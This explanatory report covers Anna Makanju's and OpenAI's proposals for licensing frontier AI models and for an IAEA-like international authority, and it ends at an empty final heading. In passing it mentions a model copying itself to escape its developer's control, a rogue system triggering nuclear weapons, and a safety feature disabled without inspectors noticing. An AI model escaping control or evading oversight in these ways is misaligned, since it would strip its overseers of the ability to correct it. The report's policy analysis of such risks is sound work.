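# Anna Makanju on licensing frontier AI and international oversight

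## Makanju's role at OpenAI and the Senate hearing of May 2023

Anna Makanju is an American lawyer and former national security official who joined OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in 2021 and led its policy work until August 2024. During those years OpenAI asked governments to license frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at least as capable as the best existing at the time. It also proposed an international authority for the most powerful future systems, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Companies rarely ask for a regulator, and senators remarked on OpenAI's request for one.

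Makanju has said little in public about licensing, and most of her known remarks on it come from a single interview in July 2023. The other sources are OpenAI's documents and the testimony and speeches of Sam Altman, its chief executive. A head of policy usually helps prepare such material, and Makanju may well have agreed with all of it, but a company's position is weak evidence of what one of its officers thinks. This report therefore attributes a statement to Makanju only if she made it under her own name, and attributes the rest to OpenAI or Altman.

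### From the Pentagon to OpenAI

Makanju started out in international courts, clerking at the International Criminal Court and the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to Stanford Law School's alumni profile *Anna Makanju*. She recalled a time when countries seemed to be "aligning as a global community on the idea of accountability", and she wanted to help build that system. She was talking about holding national leaders to account for atrocities, so it would be a stretch to infer her view of AI inspectors from this.

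After working at a law firm, Makanju became an organiser on Barack Obama's first presidential campaign and then joined his administration. At the Pentagon she handled policy on the former Soviet states and rose to chief of staff for European and NATO policy. Her later posts included director for Russia at the National Security Council, adviser at the US mission to the United Nations, and special adviser to Vice President Joe Biden, for whom she worked on the Cyprus peace process and the war in Ukraine. Aspen Security Forum's *Anna Makanju* puts her time in the administration at eight years. Most of that work was diplomacy, an unusual background for a technology lobbyist but a natural one for the talks with governments that occupied her in 2023.

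She moved into technology when the administration changed in 2017. At SpaceX she worked to widen access to Starlink, the company's satellite internet service, and in 2018 she went to Facebook. Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Anna Makanju* lists two jobs there, one on elections around the world and one on the regulation of content. She therefore worked at the largest social media company during the years when Congress was failing to regulate social media, a failure that senators raised repeatedly at the 2023 hearing.

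According to the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay, Makanju joined OpenAI in September 2021, fourteen months before the company released ChatGPT. She started as head of public policy and then became vice president of global affairs. In that role, according to the Obama Foundation's *Anna Makanju* (2023), she led OpenAI's "policy and engagement strategy".

### Going to governments first

OpenAI's strategy was to approach officials before they approached the company. In *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, the journalist Issie Lapowsky writes that Makanju was largely responsible for the company's "educational road show and charm offensive" with policymakers after ChatGPT appeared. Altman was the public face of the effort. A newspaper article from June 2023, *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda*, describes him initiating meetings with lawmakers and inviting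 them to impose sweeping rules. It also describes his 17-city tour across four continents and his meetings with the French president, the British prime minister and the president of the European Commission.

In his written evidence for the May hearing, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) mentioned that he had discussed AI with the president, the vice president and senior White House officials earlier that month. The transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) shows that the chair thanked OpenAI and IBM for having met senators privately, so several people in the room already knew OpenAI's case before Altman testified.

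It is harder to establish how officials saw Makanju. A former Biden administration official told Lapowsky that she was "a straight shooter" who "genuinely cared about AI safety". A former Obama official who now works on AI policy described her in more tactical terms, as trying to get people to listen to OpenAI and see it as constructive. The two accounts are compatible, but both come from unnamed sources in an article about Chris Lehane, her much more combative replacement, and the contrast probably makes her look a little better than she otherwise would.

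Fast Company profiled Makanju in September 2023. The Atlantic Council, a think tank where she was a non-resident fellow, summarised the profile in *Makanju featured in Fast Company on generative AI technology* (2023), saying that she promotes the benefits of generative AI while working with government institutions to reduce the risks. This describes her job fairly, but it doesn't explain why a company would volunteer to be licensed.

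Altman's stated reason at the hearing was that the technology could "go quite wrong" and that OpenAI wanted to work with the government to prevent it. Makanju's closest statement is in the Stanford Law School profile, published well after the hearing, where she said that good results from AI will not arrive by themselves and that "we have to craft the environment to ensure that it is" positive. A licensing law would be consistent with that statement, but so would school programmes or a research fund.

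### Licensing, registration and the two kinds of threshold

OpenAI's proposals turn on a pair of distinctions that are easy to blur.

Under **licensing**, a developer must get the government's permission before training or releasing a model. Senator Lindsey Graham used the example of nuclear power at the hearing. Nobody in the United States can build a nuclear plant without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Under **registration**, a developer must tell the government about a model or a training run but doesn't need permission to go ahead, much as parents register a birth without needing the registrar's approval.

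A regulator can veto a model under a licensing system, whereas a register only gives it a list of models. The list is still useful because officials can't inspect a model they don't know exists. But a company that would fight a licensing law might accept a register without much complaint.

Either rule needs a cut-off, or it would apply to every student project. A **capability threshold** sets the cut-off at a level of measured ability. OpenAI applies such thresholds to its own models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the company's Astra model had reached the level it calls "Critical" for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, with no person guiding each step. OpenAI's own rules require stronger safeguards once a model reaches this level, and a law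 could use the same kind of threshold.

A **compute threshold** is a cut-off based on the amount of computation used to train a model. For instance, a rule might cover every model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

Computation is easy to count, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. But it is only a proxy for danger, and better methods can get more capability out of less computation. Capability is much closer to what a regulator cares about, but nobody can test it until the model is built. An agency that licensed the *development* of models above a capability threshold, as OpenAI proposed in May 2023, would therefore have to decide based on a forecast.

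### The hearing of 16 May 2023

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held the hearing. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, began by playing a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and read in an imitation of his voice by cloning software trained on his speeches. The witnesses were Altman, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer Christina Montgomery, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the AI industry.

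Makanju did not testify. Lapowsky reports that she sat behind Altman. Senator Marsha Blackburn asked Altman about SoundExchange, a model for paying musicians, and he had not heard of it. "You've got your team behind you," Blackburn replied, and told him to get back to her.

Altman stated the proposal more carefully in his written testimony. He wrote that companies building the most powerful models should meet safety requirements, including internal and external tests before release and publication of the results. To ensure this, the government "should consider" combining "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities" with incentives to comply. He wrote this passage in the first person singular ("I would like to flag") but presented the general view that regulation is essential as OpenAI's belief. On paper, at least,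 licensing was Altman's recommendation, made on the company's behalf.

Because of the "or" in that wording, Congress could arguably have done what Altman suggested by setting up a register with no licences. Under that system, no official would have had the power to stop a model.

Altman also did not define the threshold, either by listing the abilities that would bring a model under the rule or by proposing a test for them. His testimony does describe some early work on testing. The Alignment Research Center, an outside safety group, had made a preliminary check of whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, could carry out certain actions autonomously. OpenAI was also working on ways to assess capabilities that could destabilise public safety or national security. The company was therefore asking for a law that relied on tests it was still developing. Altman partly allowed for this by asking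 for a flexible regime, in which a broad group of experts and organisations would write the standards and keep updating them.

Altman's opening statement at the hearing dropped registration from the proposal and said the government "might consider" "licensing and testing requirements". Graham listed the usual ways of protecting consumers from a product, namely statutes, lawsuits and agencies, and brought up the nuclear plant. He then asked whether "these tools you're creating" should need a licence. "Yes," Altman answered. "We've been calling for this. We think any", and there Graham cut in to ask whether an agency more nimble than Congress would be the best way to do it. Altman said he would be "enthusiastic about that". Graham also asked whether the agency should be able to take a licence away, and so put a company out of business. Altman replied, "Clearly, that should be part of what an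 agency can do."

Graham's question didn't specify a threshold, so Altman's reply, taken literally, meant that OpenAI needed a licence for ChatGPT. It would be unfair to rely on half a sentence, and Altman restored the limit later, when Senator John Kennedy asked him what rules to adopt. He proposed a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to the transcript in HYGO News' *Samuel Altman, CEO, OpenAI (ChatGPT) on AI regulations, Senate Hearing*. This wording is still a little unclear, because people in the field tend to use "scale" for the size of a training run and "capabilities" for what the finished model can do.

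Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI ‘Licenses’* reported that Altman's answer to Kennedy also called for safety standards for models and audits by independent experts. Altman wanted the standards to cover dangers such as a model that could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Most news reports led with the agency, which the Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) described as a US or global body with the authority to "take that license away".

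The claim that OpenAI had "been calling for this" had some basis. According to Vice, a research scientist at the company had publicly proposed a regulatory agency in April, a month before the hearing, and suggested calling it the Office for AI Safety and Infrastructure Security. The licensing idea therefore does not appear to have been Makanju's invention.

The other witnesses disagreed about whether to create a new agency. Marcus wanted one at Cabinet level, while Montgomery did not think one was necessary. IBM favoured what it called precision regulation, with rules for particular uses of AI, strictest where the risk to people is greatest, and none for the technology itself. When pressed on whether the tools should need a licence, Montgomery said "some of them, potentially, yes", which did not impress Graham. But IBM's objection is serious, because a regulator would license a model before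 anyone knows how people will use it, and the same model can draft a school essay or give bad advice on drug interactions.

Senator Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". He asked what a US agency could do about models from abroad. Marcus had suggested an international agency, and Altman agreed that something global was necessary. "We've done it before with the IAEA," Altman said, meaning the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear activity and sets nuclear safety standards. Altman argued that this was practical because training a leading model takes specialised chips, few companies have enough of them, and the United States has leverage over those companies, so it could set standards that other countries would have to join. When Graham raised China, Altman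 conceded that the answer need not be a world organisation, as long as some set of controls had global effect. OpenAI repeated the nuclear comparison in a post later that month.

Outside the hearing, critics complained mainly about competition. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told Vice that OpenAI and Google could use licensing to slow down smaller rivals that lacked the money or lawyers to comply. He also warned of regulatory capture, in which companies choose the rules they are willing to follow. Vice questioned whether the US government could enforce licences, since developers all over the world write AI software and many give it away.

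Altman's point about chips partly answers the second complaint, as long as the most capable models need rare hardware. Whether the first complaint holds depends almost entirely on where the threshold is set. A high enough threshold would exempt every small company and bind only OpenAI and a few others, but one set at the level of the models already on sale in May 2023 would have protected the firms selling them.

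## The May 2023 proposal for an international authority

Six days after the Senate hearing, OpenAI published a short blog post, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), that turned Altman's remark about the nuclear watchdog into the outline of a plan. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The authors thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would outperform experts in most fields and produce as much as one of the largest companies of the day. They also thought such systems might threaten human existence, so they wanted governments to start preparing before anyone built one.

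### What OpenAI proposed

The proposal began with coordination among the leading developers, which could happen in two ways. Major governments could set up one big project and bring existing efforts into it, or the developers could agree to cap how much the capability of frontier models grows each year, backed by a new international organisation.

A cap on the growth of AI capability is a remarkable suggestion from an AI company, but the proposal specified no rate or unit, and capability has no standard unit of measurement. A cap on training compute would be easier to define, but compute is only a proxy for capability.

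The proposal said the world would probably "eventually need something like an IAEA". An international authority would oversee any project above a certain threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, restrict how far they deployed a system, and dictate how well they secured it. It could find these projects by tracking computing power and energy use, because a huge training run needs many chips and a great deal of electricity. The proposal claimed only that tracking gave "some hope" that the idea was workable.

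Under the proposal, companies would first volunteer to follow some of the rules that an international agency might one day impose. Individual countries would then adopt the rules themselves, and the agency would come last. It would deal only with existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to national governments. This order is practical because treaties take years, but the proposal set no date or trigger for moving from one stage to the next, so it could easily have stalled at the voluntary stage.

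Models below "a significant capability threshold" would be exempt from all of this, so companies and open-source projects could build them without "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". That phrase suggests the authors had licences in mind for models above the threshold, although licensing isn't on their list of the authority's powers. They treated existing systems as exempt and judged the risks similar to those of other internet technologies. The emphasis had changed considerably from Altman's "yes" when Graham asked whether "these tools" should need a licence. Quartz complained that it was unclear which models the exemption covered, and OpenAI became more specific only in June and July, when it set the threshold for licences above GPT-4.

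The proposal also called for research on how to make a superintelligence safe, which it described as an open question. This leaves a gap in the plan, because inspectors can't test a system against a safety standard that nobody yet knows how to write.

"Governance of superintelligence" argued that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail, because the cost of building it falls every year and more groups are trying. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the proposal, since an authority that capped growth or held back a dangerous system would need much of the same surveillance. And if the cost keeps falling, dangerous systems will need fewer chips and less power, so tracking chips and power will detect fewer of them.

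### Makanju's connection to the post and her remarks at Davos

Altman wrote the post with two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI named Makanju in the acknowledgments, along with Miles Brundage, Jade Leung, John Schulman, Helen Toner and Wojciech Zaremba. The names are in alphabetical order, with no indication of what anyone contributed, so she may have shaped the whole proposal or read one draft. In public, it was Altman who kept making the comparison to the IAEA. In June 2023, TribLive carried a report of him citing the agency as an example of how the world had come together to oversee nuclear power.

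Makanju herself endorsed an international regime in January 2024, in a podcast interview at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. The host asked whether she had an "elevator pitch" on governing AI. According to the machine-made transcript (World Economic Forum, 2024), she answered that the one thing OpenAI was "very confident in" was wanting "a global regime that includes every country" to deal with catastrophic risk. She credited the comparison with nuclear oversight to Altman: "Sam often talks about it as the IAEA model for AI."

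When the host asked how such an agency would work, though, she spoke more tentatively, saying "I can imagine" as she described two jobs for it. It would set "very specific guardrails" to prevent a model from inflicting particular harms, and it would share out the benefits. Countries that put the guardrails in place might get access to computing power, or models tailored to their needs.

The May 2023 post does not include this bargain. The bargain resembles the one behind the IAEA, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology as well as policing it. It also makes the proposal more plausible, because few countries would volunteer for inspection and get nothing in return. This is the closest Makanju comes in the interview to a distinct view on international oversight.

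The host pointed out that international relations were not in a cooperative phase. Makanju admitted that discussions weren't "very advanced", but said that even during the Cold War countries managed to set up inspections of nuclear sites, because doing so was in each nation's interest. She was "somewhat optimistic" about China, which was regulating AI at home and was active in the United Nations' work on the subject. Her example of a catastrophe was a rogue system setting off nuclear weapons. She also said that catastrophic risk was not necessarily OpenAI's primary focus, and that the company was building AI because of the technology's benefits.

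Although she endorsed the proposal, she thought it "quite difficult" for one overarching regime to cover every effect of AI on every sector. For most purposes she preferred the approach of President Biden's 2023 executive order, which told each federal agency to work out rules for its own field.

On the podcast, Makanju said, "I don't think anyone should trust companies to self-regulate." In the same answer, she defended the Frontier Model Forum, a safety group that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic had set up, arguing that companies know most about their own models and can help regulators decide where to put thresholds. A written summary of the podcast, the World Economic Forum's *AI* (2024), describes her as an advocate of international consensus and, misleadingly, of "self-regulation within companies".

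### How IAEA safeguards work

The IAEA calls its system of checks **safeguards**. The agency can inspect a state's nuclear plants only if the state has signed an agreement. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards explained*, the aim is to verify independently that the state does not misuse its facilities or divert material from peaceful uses. The IAEA (2015) reports that the vast majority of these agreements are with countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. These countries have promised not to acquire such weapons and to put all their nuclear material under safeguards.

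A state's own accounting system first measures how much nuclear material the country has received, produced, shipped or lost, according to a tutorial from NTI, a nuclear security non-profit. The government then declares its materials and facilities to the IAEA.

Inspectors visit to check the declaration. They count fuel rods and containers of uranium or plutonium powder, take their own measurements, and compare the results with the declared figures and the plant operator's records. If somebody has removed a container, the totals won't match. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, calls this material accountancy and describes it as the agency's basic method. Containment and surveillance measures, such as seals and cameras, help show whether anyone has moved material between visits. According to a 2021 booklet from the US Department of Energy, inspectors also verify the design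 of facilities, which makes it harder to hide a route for removing material.

If a state breaks its agreement, the IAEA can't do much to punish it. The agency's board of governors can report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions, but any of the council's five permanent members can veto them. Those five are also the countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states.

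### Can anyone count AI?

Declarations could be adapted to AI fairly easily. A company could report its largest data centres and training runs to its own government, which would pass the list to an international agency. This registration would match the order in OpenAI's plan, in which national systems come before the international one.

Counting is more controversial. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis, writing for the London think tank Chatham House, argued that it would fail. They explained that a country cannot build nuclear weapons without special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and that inspectors can detect tiny traces of these. By contrast, AI is essentially software with countless ordinary uses, and open-source developers give it away. They concluded that AI would be "difficult, if not impossible, to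 contain".

The best reply is that the inspectors would count the machines. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher whom the company had thanked alongside Makanju in 2023, made this case in a 2025 essay, *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*. Brundage argues that an agency could locate the biggest data centres, much as the IAEA keeps track of enriched uranium. Its inspectors could check that no chips had gone missing and that nobody was leaving with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on a thumb drive.

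Brundage thinks chips are easier to monitor than nuclear material. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, while a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the most advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines for producing them. Brundage isn't a neutral judge because he was involved with the idea, but his point about supply chains is valid regardless.

OpenAI's exemption for projects below the threshold also answers more of the Chatham House objection than Afina and Lewis allowed for. They conceded that training can take heavy investment and supercomputers. Under the exemption, the authority would have to contain only the few projects above the threshold, not AI in general, and it would not oversee a student running a small open-source model.

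The reply is much weaker once training is over, because compute tracking is a decent way to find out who is training a frontier model but a poor way to control one that has leaked. Stolen plutonium would be missing from an inventory, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so every chip could be accounted for while a copy runs in another country. Brundage also limits his claim to the largest data centres and the most capable models. He writes that keeping track of the top ten of each may be very feasible, because each represents an investment of billions of dollars, but that the top hundred would be much harder.

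### What inspectors would find, and whom they would inspect

A nuclear inspector mostly wants to know how much material there is, but an AI inspector would have to work out what a model can do and whether its safeguards are switched on. Brundage calls this the "last mile" problem. In his example, a company quietly disables a safety feature because it is slowing down an effort to automate AI research, and counting chips would not reveal the change.

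The authority OpenAI proposed would also need powers that the IAEA lacks. National regulators, not the IAEA, decide whether a reactor may run. A body that can restrict a model's deployment would be more like an international version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the example Graham gave at the hearing. Governments have been much less willing to hand over such decisions.

The worst mismatch is perhaps in who gets inspected. Most safeguards agreements bind countries that have given up nuclear weapons and do not cover the arsenals of the nuclear-weapon states. An AI authority would have to start with the leaders, which are American and Chinese companies. Makanju's Cold War precedent is therefore weaker than it sounds. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, during what the historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, calls "a tense phase of the Cold War". This shows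 that rivals can create an inspectorate, but Washington and Moscow did not create it to inspect each other's bombs.

### Enforcement

Mike Watson of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, criticized the idea in June 2023. He wrote that "we're already doomed" if the alarmists are right about AI and try to fix it with something like the IAEA.

The IAEA's record gives him some support. Secret weapons programmes are the agency's hardest problem, according to a briefing from Old Dominion University, and North Korea used one to build a complete arsenal. North Korea had expelled inspectors and left the agency in 1994, according to Quartz, which also reports that the IAEA's director general said in 2019 that the agency was struggling to keep up with inspections.

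But Afina and Lewis, who reject the nuclear model for AI, call the agency's safeguards "extraordinarily successful", except in Iraq in the late 1980s. They credit it with discovering several violations and helping to reverse most of them. Such a regime is worth having even if some countries cheat. Brundage makes a similar case for AI. Common minimum standards, with audits of everyone who has very large amounts of computing power, would assure each competitor that the others were doing the basics, so nobody would have to abandon caution to keep up.

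Whether this answers Watson depends on how bad a single failure would be. The world has lived with a nuclear-armed North Korea. But OpenAI justified the authority by the possibility of an existential catastrophe, and against that danger an inspectorate that catches most violators may not be enough. Watson's objection is therefore strongest if one accepts OpenAI's reason for wanting the agency, and much weaker if the danger is serious but survivable.

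Time is another difficulty. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from a bomb, so that others could respond in time if it decided to build one. Brundage thinks the equivalent period for some specific change in AI could conceivably be hours, minutes or even seconds, though he adds that the most dangerous activities may take months. The safeguards process follows an annual cycle, which would be far too slow if the period were hours or less.

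He also points out that few people doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran in 2025, yet Israel and the United States bombed the country anyway. An inspectorate can establish the facts, but governments decide what to do about them. RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility* warns that the strikes, and Tehran's criticism of the agency, could undermine the agency's work well beyond Iran.

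### Agreeing on the danger

In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023), Ian Stewart, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation, raised the political objection that states act together against a threat only after they agree on what it is and that it is credible. States had seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but nobody, he wrote, had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. Afina and Lewis went further, saying there was "no hard scientific evidence" of catastrophic risk and that the fear of it was drawing attention away from harm AI was already doing, especially to minorities and people in developing countries.

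Both were reasonable to write in June 2023, but the claim about evidence has held up less well. In September 2026, OpenAI rated its own Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, which is evidence that the model could cause large-scale harm, though not that it could lead to extinction.

At Davos, Makanju responded to the kind of objection Stewart raises by saying that "no one wants an AI system" that harms huge numbers of people or escapes control. Brundage makes the same argument and adds biological weapons to the list. States might well agree to forbid a few outcomes without sharing a theory of how AI could cause them, but they would still need to agree on what to test. Makanju acknowledged to the host at Davos that discussion of catastrophic risks had so far been "fairly theoretical". Six months later, in the Aspen Security Forum's *Democratic Resilience in the Age of AI* (2024), she said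 that people didn't even know what catastrophic risk meant or how to measure it, and praised the US government's AI Safety Institute for working on a scientific basis for regulation. She wanted the United States to lead on rules and did not mention an international agency. Her remarks at Aspen are compatible with those at Davos, but she put the science first there, which is close to what Stewart was asking for.

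Stewart also pointed to the dominant role of private companies in AI, according to a summary in Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*. This is a smaller problem than it looks, because private companies also run nuclear plants, and IAEA inspectors already check operators' records under agreements with their governments.

Afina and Lewis preferred a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses evidence and has no inspectors. The United Nations has ended up closer to their idea than to OpenAI's. Secretary-General António Guterres supported an IAEA for AI soon after the May 2023 post, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which itself predicts a patchwork of institutions. But his advisory group stopped short of recommending a new agency, as one of its members explained in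 GZERO Media's *What the UN sees in AI*. It proposed a scientific panel, a global fund and a small AI office instead. By July 2026, according to UN News (2026), the UN had a panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue in which member states discuss AI governance. Neither has inspectors. OpenAI was still asking for more in May 2026, when it proposed a global body led by the United States and including China, according to The Express Tribune's *AI meets geopolitics* (2026).

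## Licensing only above GPT-4: the statements of June and July 2023

Makanju's fullest known comments on licensing come from an interview for Bloomberg Law's *Internal Policy Memo Shows How OpenAI Is Willing to Be Regulated*, published on 20 July 2023. She said OpenAI wasn't "pushing" for licences but thought them a "realistic" way for governments to track emerging systems. She thought licences should cover only models more powerful than GPT-4, and that the rules should spare smaller startups.

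It is surprising that Makanju rejected the word "pushing", since Altman had told senators in May that OpenAI had "been calling for this". The leaked memo behind the story may explain why. OpenAI drafted it as a list of policy commitments after White House officials met Altman and other technology executives on 4 May. According to Bloomberg Law, the memo shows that OpenAI supported the idea of requiring a government licence for anyone developing advanced AI systems. It also suggests that the company was willing to reveal more about the data behind its image generators. Makanju's position was roughly that OpenAI would accept a licensing rule but was not campaigning for one. She still sounds noticeably less enthusiastic about licensing than Altman did.

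Her other statements that month were general and didn't mention licences. The White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies the day after the interview appeared. Makanju said in OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* that the commitments added "specific and concrete practices" to the discussion of new laws. When the Frontier Model Forum launched, Google's *Frontier Model Forum* quoted her as saying that AI's benefits would require "oversight and governance".

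### What OpenAI told the telecommunications agency

OpenAI gave the details in its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), submitted on 12 June to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency that had asked how to hold AI developers to account. Most of the document describes OpenAI's existing safety practices. In the last part, OpenAI supported both registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. In his written testimony in May, Altman had proposed one or the other.

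Under the registration rule, developers would disclose training runs they expected to produce a highly capable model, so officials would learn about a model before it existed. OpenAI wanted the government to guard this information closely. That is sensible, because a list of frontier training runs could also help thieves.

A developer would then need a licence to create a model "likely to prove more capable than models previously shown to be safe". Licence holders might have to assess a model's risks before release and adopt state-of-the-art safeguards for security and deployment.

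OpenAI's most far-reaching suggestion, made in a single sentence, was that licensing computing providers, the companies that rent out chips, could be "a powerful complementary tool for enforcement". It didn't explain how, but presumably a cloud company would risk losing its own licence if it let an unlicensed developer do a huge training run. This would make gatekeepers of a few large firms, including Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor.

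Ten days later, Altman gave senators nearly the same text in his written answers, *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023). He left out the computing providers and added that OpenAI hadn't solved how to define the models precisely or how to avoid burdening smaller firms. He also described OpenAI's internal procedure, in which a safety board reviewed models likely to be much more capable than those OpenAI had already released but didn't review models similar to existing ones. The licensing proposal would apply much the same rule to the whole industry, with a government agency in place of the board.

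Both documents defend licensing by listing air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, in that order. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), lists the same four industries in the same order. Its authors, who wrote as individuals, include the OpenAI researchers Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe and Miles Brundage. The overlap doesn't prove who drafted what, but it suggests that OpenAI's policy researchers supplied much of the licensing proposal. There is no comparable sign that Makanju contributed to it.

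### Licences, or just a register?

Makanju's argument, as Bloomberg reported it, has three steps:

1. Governments need to know when somebody is building a system that could do serious harm.
2. Some developers won't tell them voluntarily.
3. Governments should therefore require permits.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but the third doesn't follow from them, because governments would also learn what they need to know from mandatory registration.

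Anderljung and colleagues discuss disclosure rules, audits and whistleblower protection as ways to give regulators "visibility", and separately discuss licences as a way to make developers comply with safety standards. Their case for licences is that a licence can stop a company before it breaks the rules, whereas fines punish it afterwards. They add that waiting until release may be too late, because thieves can steal a model before then and companies test and use models internally before launch.

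Makanju's argument does lead to licensing if we add the premise that some harms are too severe to deal with afterwards. She may well have believed this, but the reason she gave was tracking, and a register can do most of that.

A licence might still produce better information, because an applicant who needs approval has a strong reason to provide convincing evidence, while a developer filling in a form may write as little as possible. Other tools can narrow this gap. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* recommends compulsory reporting of harmful incidents and outside audits under government oversight, which would let officials check companies' claims without a drastic increase in staff. A licensing agency would need many more people able to evaluate a frontier model.

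The second step is also a problem for licensing, because a developer who refuses to report a model probably won't apply for a licence either. Under both systems, officials need an independent way to find secret training runs. OpenAI's idea about computing providers could supply one, and it would work equally well with a register, because a cloud company could ask for a registration number instead of a licence.

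### Which models would need a licence?

A startup that built a model slightly better than GPT-4 in late 2023 would have needed a licence under the rule Makanju described in July. It could almost certainly have gone ahead freely under OpenAI's May post, which was about superintelligence and exempted models below a "significant capability threshold".

Under the June comment, whether the startup needs a licence depends on what "previously shown to be safe" means. It needs one if GPT-4 is the most capable model shown to be safe, but not if a much stronger model has also been shown to be safe. If nobody has shown that GPT-4 is safe, even a model that only matches it might need a licence. OpenAI didn't say who would have to show that a model is safe, or to what standard.

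This moving bar has an advantage for small companies, because the leading developer would have to prove the safety of each new level of capability, and everyone behind it could then build up to that level without a licence. Anderljung and colleagues discuss a similar rule and like that it would adjust as regulators learn more. But the rule depends on a forecast of the new model's abilities, and they point out that a smaller model might use a better algorithm or better data.

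Safety also depends on how a company releases a model. OpenAI runs GPT-4 on servers it controls, so it can watch for abuse and block users. Evidence that GPT-4 is safe under those conditions does little to show that an equally capable model would be safe if anybody could download and modify it.

Makanju's threshold was clear and close to the one in the White House commitments. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) explains that where those commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". That excluded GPT-4 and its main competitors. Makanju may have meant "GPT-4" as shorthand for the frontier, and a remark to a reporter need not be as precise as a draft statute. Taken literally, though, a threshold fixed at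 GPT-4 would become outdated as models improved.

### How the bar would age

Makanju gave no compute figure, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training compute. The numbers below are therefore only illustrative.

The usual estimate of training compute is:

**operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

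Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 operations, or 3 × 10^25. President Biden's order of October 2023, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. The example model falls well short of that threshold and would need about 33 trillion tokens to reach it. The order created a form of registration, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

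According to Anderljung and colleagues, 10^26 operations was perhaps more than anyone had used to train a model by July 2023, and would have cost around $100 million or more in computing alone. At that cost, a small startup would not have crossed the threshold by accident.

Suppose that matching GPT-4 took 3 × 10^25 operations in 2023. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan note in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. If the compute needed for language models fell at the same pace, a developer in 2030 could match GPT-4 with about 7 × 10^23 operations, enough to train a model with 57 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens.

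The hypothetical 2030 model would cost up to $3 million to train, judging by the cost of a similar model. Falcon, one of the best open-source language models of mid-2023, had 40 billion parameters and was trained on about a trillion tokens, which required 2.4 × 10^23 operations. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that such a model would cost less than $1 million to train, and the 2030 model would need nearly three times as much compute. That is less than a hundredth of the executive order's threshold, yet any improvement on the model would need a licence if the bar stayed fixed at GPT-4. Actual progress was faster than in this example. By 2026 developers had released free models well beyond the original GPT-4, so Makanju's rule, taken literally, would now cover many of the small companies she wanted to spare.

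More models cross a fixed compute threshold each year as companies spend more on training, while better methods make the models below it more capable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 operations, the level at which EU law presumes a systemic risk. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will reach that level by the end of 2028.

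Epoch AI concludes in its forecast that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggest instead that the threshold fall by formula as algorithms improve, much as some sums in US law rise with inflation. Raising the threshold keeps the regulator's workload manageable and its attention on the leaders, while lowering it keeps models of a given level of danger covered by the law. Makanju said she was worried about harmful systems, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but she also wanted to protect startups, which is a reason to raise it.

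### Would licensing work?

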